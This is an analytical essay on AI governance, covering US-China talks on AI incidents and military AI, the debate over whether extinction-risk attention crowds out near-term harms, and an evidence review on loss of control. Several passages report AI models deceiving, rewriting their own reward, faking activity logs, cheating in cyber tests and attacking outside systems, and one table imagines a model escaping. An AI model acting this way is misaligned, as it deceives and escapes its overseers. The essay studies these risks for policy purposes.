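CNN published the story on 18 September. Two days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials met their Chinese counterparts for eight hours in New York and discussed an incident channel. Wang Zhiyuan infers from the dates that the story and the meeting were connected, but neither government has confirmed this. The two countries already had other reasons to talk. Trump and Xi had discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May. Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that nobody signed anything, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth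 said afterwards that both sides had agreed to keep discussing guardrails (Mitchell, 2026, *Hegseth*).

### A dialogue with two names

At their September summit, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, but they described these in different terms. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for "SI incidents" on the night of the summit's final day. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), published earlier that day, said the summit appeared to have ended without an agreement on AI. The Chinese list of results, reproduced in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), refers to an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents" in the seventh of its eight items.

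The two accounts are otherwise close, though the White House said the next exchange would take place "by" November and China said "in" November. The White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese list doesn't mention such an agreement and uses "AI" throughout.

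The lack of a definition of an incident matters more than the channel's name. Berkowitz found it unclear what would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Wang Zhiyuan described the channel as still a concept and said the main dispute was over who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security. China wanted a reciprocal arrangement in which the United States would not set the threshold alone.

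Three possible calls show why the threshold is hard to agree.

| Event | Reason to call | Reason to stay silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A chatbot's false report sends forces towards a Chinese ship | A warning could prevent shooting | It would reveal an intelligence failure and a planned operation |
| An American company's model escapes and reaches Chinese servers | Only the Chinese authorities can shut those servers down | They might capture a copy of the model's weights |
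| A Chinese model helps criminals attack American hospitals | The developer could block the accounts | The call might sound like an accusation |

The first case is a reliability failure, the second could be loss of control, and the third is misuse. A channel for "AI incidents" could handle all three, but different people would need to answer in each case. A military duty officer could stop a boarding party but would probably be little help in finding copies of a model. According to the same Chinese list, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication, which might suit the first case better.

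### Bessent's account of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for their third summit of the year. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, and that the United States had tightened limits on exports of advanced chips to China just before the meeting. Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not how to define it. Given his government's new terminology, he may have meant either machines far more capable than people or just AI in general.

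Bessent was more specific the next day. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that SI makes (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). He ranked this among the trip's main achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

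Press reports of the agreement, including AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), rely on Bessent's account. Xi usually says that AI should always remain under human control. This is broader than Bessent's version because it also covers civilian AI, but it is vaguer and doesn't commit any military to anything specific.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
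| --- | --- | --- |
| Lima, November 2024 | People control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and incident channel on "SI", and agreement on that name | A dialogue and incident channel on "AI" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | According to Bessent, people involved in every military decision that uses AI | China's general position, which predates the talks, is that AI should always remain under human control |

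Taken literally, Bessent's version would require a large change at the Pentagon. Its directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require a person to approve each strike, and ships rely on defences that can fire at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could approve each shot. He may have meant only that people should set the limits within which such weapons operate, which the directive already requires. The Pentagon, rather than Bessent's Treasury, would also have to carry out any such promise.

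Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Even if they did, compliance would be difficult to check. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a drone that waits for an operator's approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't, and either government could switch its drones from one kind to the other with a software update.

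## Whether attention to one kind of risk crowds out the other

Attention to one risk crowds out attention to another only if both draw on the same limited resource and that resource would otherwise have gone to the neglected risk. American officials spent eight hours in New York discussing AI incidents with China. They could not also spend those hours on faulty medical software, so the first condition was met, but the second was not, because a Treasury secretary would not have spent them on that anyway. The argument over crowding out is mostly about the first condition, though the second is harder to establish.

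### Who says what

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates how AI affects people's rights, thinks talk of superintelligence draws attention and money away from harms that AI already causes. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make this case for AlgorithmWatch in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, arguing that people who treat superintelligence as inevitable stop asking which AI systems society wants and ask only how to align the one they expect.

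Loi and colleagues also object to how some people who worry about extinction multiply its probability by the number of lives at stake, including those of future generations. If 10^15 people might live in the future, lowering the probability of extinction by one in ten billion would save 100,000 lives in expectation, more than most hospitals could save. They conclude that this reasoning is designed to override present harms, so the two camps can't have a real dialogue while it dominates. But the result depends heavily on counting future people. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the same reduction saves 0.8 of a life in expectation, and fixing a faulty insulin program might easily save more.

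It is also hard to find a government that reasons this way. The EU's expert group came close in 2018, when it weighed small probabilities against great harm in a sentence of its draft guidelines, but it cut that sentence from the final text.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argues more narrowly that, because resources are limited, policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks. It supports the Paris summit's move away from existential risks. It accepts that protective measures will become necessary as general AI gets closer, but it describes general AI as remote, with "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research as well as an ordinary human technician. That premise no longer holds, since AI companies are now racing to automate their own research. By the commentary's own reasoning,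 the control problem should now get a larger share of attention than it did in 2025.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, written by a group of AI researchers and published in Noema, suggests how the crowding out might happen. People and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about what deserves it, so a dramatic topic can draw everyone at once. The complaint that AI doomsday talk takes attention from immediate threats is still common. Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, reported in November that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, had made it.

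Others fear that governments busy with present problems will be unprepared for worse ones. A third group thinks the same work can reduce both kinds of risk. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, recommends the methods that made aircraft and medicines safer, such as backup systems, continuous monitoring and reports of near misses. Legislators could require these without deciding whether superintelligence is possible. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise argue that fixing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

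Kasirzadeh also worries that talk of extinction sidelines the engineers who fix today's systems, but her data suggest this had not happened in published research. With Balint Gyevnar, she reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Very few dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical remedies. The review probably undercounts work on extreme risks, because much of it appears only in preprints and blog posts.

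The usual objection to shared methods is that they won't scale to superintelligence. Kasirzadeh replies that aircraft inspection also began simply and improved over decades as engineers learned from failures. The analogy is weakest for the worst cases, because people can learn from an aircraft crash but might not be able to after a permanent loss of control.

### What the survey experiments found

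*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests whether stories about extinction make people care less about present harms. It reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a catastrophic threat, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

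The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on views of immediate harms was less consistent.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | June 2024 experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Up 0.18 | Up 0.12, not significant after adjustment |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Up 0.36, not significant after adjustment | Up 0.07, not significant |
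| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | Down 0.42, just short of significance after adjustment | Up 0.11, not significant |

The adjustment accounts for the striking results that some tests will produce by chance when researchers run many of them. The 0.42 drop is the only sign of distraction in the table, and it isn't trivial. But it did not recur in the June experiment, which Hoes and Gilardi designed partly to repeat the earlier ones, with 4,800 participants instead of 3,000. People in every group also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

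These results are evidence against the claim that hearing about extinction makes people less concerned about bias. They are weaker evidence about the effects of months of news coverage, since participants read a few short items and answered immediately. Participants could also rate their concern about one danger higher without lowering it for another. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones.

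Stories about AI causing human extinction may not engage the public enough to crowd out much attention to other risks. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) draw on message tests and earlier research to argue that such stories have failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to grasp exponential growth. Concern rose more when messages were about jobs, relationships or mental health.

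### Worry is not a budget

People can worry more about two risks at once, but a parliamentary committee with 20 days for hearings can't spend 15 on each. Public concern is therefore weak evidence of how governments divide money or legislative time. Officials also respond to lobbyists, crises and their own ministers, any of which might direct attention to a risk that the public ignores. Surveys of officials, such as *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, cover more relevant people, but they still measure opinions rather than spending.

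Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, and that governments were helping to pay for Britain's Alignment Project. As an example of political access, they cite a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy that placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

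This shows that people worried about advanced AI have money and access, but not that either would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. A funder preoccupied with extinction might have spent the $336 million on preventing pandemics instead. Groups that work on present harms also raised more money as talk of extinction grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after hundreds of prominent people signed a statement on extinction risk, the foundation gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

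These grants might have been larger without the competition, and a few foundations don't represent the whole field. Government budgets are harder to compare because most spending on reliability is included in equipment purchases. A proper test would compare the same agencies' spending on both concerns before and after 2023. Until someone does that, the claim that control research took money from near-term work remains unproven.

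### How the evidence review kept score

Diverting resources to the control problem would be a worse mistake if the problem were imaginary. In an October 2026 review, Uuk and colleagues graded loss of control "weakly plausible". They scored each of the 19 studies once for every relevant property it tested, which produced 25 assessments.

Each study received a mark of reasonable, cautionary or insufficient for its measurement, coverage and realism. A single insufficient mark made the result speculative. Otherwise, mostly cautionary marks made it weak evidence for or against the property, and mostly reasonable marks made it strong evidence.

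Strategic deception, in which a model creates false beliefs to get some other result, had the most evidence. Four assessments were weakly in favour, one was weakly against and two were speculative. In most of these studies, researchers had prompted or strongly guided the model, so it remained unclear whether a model would deceive people without that.

The evidence on reward hacking had a similar problem. In one study, researchers trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. Some models then rewrote their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in under 1 per cent of cases, but further training did not eliminate it.

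Only one of the 25 assessments counted as strong evidence, and it went against the concern about long-term control. The models in that study failed tasks that required knowledge of their own situation. No study received the top rating for how well its findings apply outside the laboratory.

The reviewers rated six of the eight properties weakly plausible, but these grades depend on how strictly they marked. Under stricter marking, all of the six except deception would become speculative. Under more generous marking, deception and agency (the ability to pursue goals independently) would become highly plausible.

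The method has other limits. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results. They mostly examined what models can do rather than what they tend to do. They left out passive loss of control and did not model how the properties might combine, although a model that can both copy itself and deceive people is more worrying than two models that each have only one of those abilities.

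Critics of the attention given to superintelligence can fairly cite the review, but they should cite both of its warnings. Uuk and colleagues write that overestimating the risk could divert regulators from more immediate and measurable harms, and that underestimating it could mean safeguards don't keep up as AI improves. They also argue that risks with complicated causes tend to look less well supported than comparably dangerous risks with simple causes, so regulators shouldn't demand the same standard of proof for both. The lead author works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so the review's cautious grade would be hard to dismiss as the work of sceptics.

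### What 2026 added

The best reply to the review is that some of the evidence it found missing has since emerged. This evidence includes the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, the faked activity logs that investigators later found, the British institute's July incident and the cheating in British cyber tests.

The OpenAI and British tests were meant to measure hacking skill, which weakens the objection that researchers had scripted the deception. The targets outside the test networks were also real. Such incidents therefore deserve a higher rating than most of the 19 studies on whether laboratory results hold elsewhere.

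The incidents would do worse on whether they measure the right thing, because an accident has no control group and a model may attack a stranger's computer because it wrongly believes the computer is part of the test. They also provide evidence mainly of deception and reward hacking, and much less of resistance to shutdown, since the British institute stopped its runs easily. "Weakly plausible" was a fair grade for the models of mid-2025 but is probably too low for deception and reward hacking in the models of late 2026.

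### The closing window

Governments that wait for better evidence may lose the ability to act on it. Barnett (2026) makes this argument in *The Closing Window*, written for MIRI, a non-profit that advised the White House in 2016. He asks whether governments could still halt AI development if they later decided it was too dangerous, but doesn't ask them to halt it now.

Barnett imagines an international agreement that bans training runs above a certain size. States would gather AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that would make the limit easier to evade, and check one another's compliance. The plan focuses on training because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, while a handful can run the finished model. Nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model is gone, so governments would need to act before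 anyone trained a dangerous one.

He lists 15 developments that could make such an agreement harder or impossible, including smuggled chips, AI companies' political influence and war between the United States and China. He considers five of them almost impossible to reverse. Three of the five involve creating or releasing dangerous models, and the other two are new methods that make AI more efficient or capable.

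Estimates of how fast the computing needed for a given capability falls range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today. It would take more than eight years at the slower rate, or a little over two at the faster one, before ten of the same chips could train it in the same time. By then, a limit on large training runs would not stop someone from training that model.

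This directly answers the White House's 2016 claim that governments should adopt almost the same policies whether or not the fears were justified. Tracking chips makes sense mainly if the fears might be justified, and it gets harder every year. Barnett says governments should act early because there are no clear points of no return. But a government could apply that reasoning in any year, and would never conclude from it that acting was premature.

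The proposals compete with near-term safety less than one might expect. Mandatory incident reports and whistleblower protection would serve both near-term safety and long-term control. Chip tracking wouldn't make a diagnostic program more reliable, but the work would fall mostly to export-control and customs officials, who don't test diagnostic programs.

A more serious conflict concerns adoption. Barnett expects restraint to become politically harder as hospitals, armies and businesses come to depend on AI, although his plan would let them keep using existing models. Successful work on near-term safety might add to that dependence, because people rely more on systems that work.

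He describes the present costs of his proposals as relatively small. One of them is to limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and have them rent computing from large data centres instead. That could be a considerable cost for a country trying to build its own AI industry.

### African governments and the competition from development

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, examined what African governments say they want from AI. They rated how much weight was given to development and safety in each of 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from 2023 to 2026, and in the strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the African Union.

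All 14 strategies put high emphasis on development. Safety got a high rating in only two, Nigeria's and Morocco's, a low rating in six, and a rating in between in the other six. Governments that discussed safety mostly wrote about disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. They paid little attention to what Iluobe and Selvan call structural safety, which includes the concentration of power, dependence on foreign technology, and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

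These categories don't match the distinction between near-term safety and the control problem. Disinformation is usually misuse, and a country can depend on foreign technology that works perfectly. The ratings are also the two authors' judgements of what governments publish, which may differ from what governments do. Ethiopia's strategy got a medium-to-high rating for safety, but its leaders' statements got a low one. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI."

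Even so, the study is useful because it measures official priorities directly. Morocco rated high on safety in both its strategy and its public statements, and Iluobe and Selvan found that it had gone further than any other African country in emphasising the risks of advanced AI. If the two kinds of safety competed, a government so concerned about present harms should have said less than others about advanced AI. One country proves little, but across the sample both kinds of safety seem to have competed mainly with development.

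One explanation is that safety is a luxury that governments will fund once they have paid for electricity and schools. Iluobe and Selvan find this incomplete because disinformation and job losses are already happening and because technology companies help set the agenda. They call the trade-off between safety and innovation largely artificial.

The argument that the trade-off between the two kinds of risk is artificial is less convincing when specialists are scarce. Suppose an African ministry has six AI specialists. It could assign all of them to checking whether a health chatbot gives safe advice in local languages, which matters because tests designed elsewhere don't transfer reliably to African conditions. Or it could send two of them to international work on frontier models, where Africa has little representation. Only one African country takes part in the network of safety institutes.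 Sending two specialists would give the ministry some influence over rules that will affect it, but it would lose a third of its capacity to test the chatbot.

### Which resource runs short

The evidence that attention to one kind of risk crowds out the other is stronger for staff than for law. President Joe Biden's order of October 2023, issued at the height of public argument about extinction, covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as AI that evades human control. One order doesn't settle the matter, because a president can add topics to an order more easily than legislators can find time for them. But where governments have dropped or delayed rules on present harms, the Trump administration's political objections to work on bias, the EU's unfinished technical standards and similar causes usually explain it better than concern about superintelligence does.

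Skilled staff are harder to share. In the EU's 36-person evaluation unit, someone who spends a month testing a model for deception can't spend that month testing how well it resists requests for help with a weapon, although a few tests serve work on both misuse and control. In large governments, the people who test frontier models are rarely the ones who inspect cars or medical software, so the competition is mostly among different frontier risks. In a small ministry, the same few people may have to do all of it, so work on the control problem can take time away from near-term safety.
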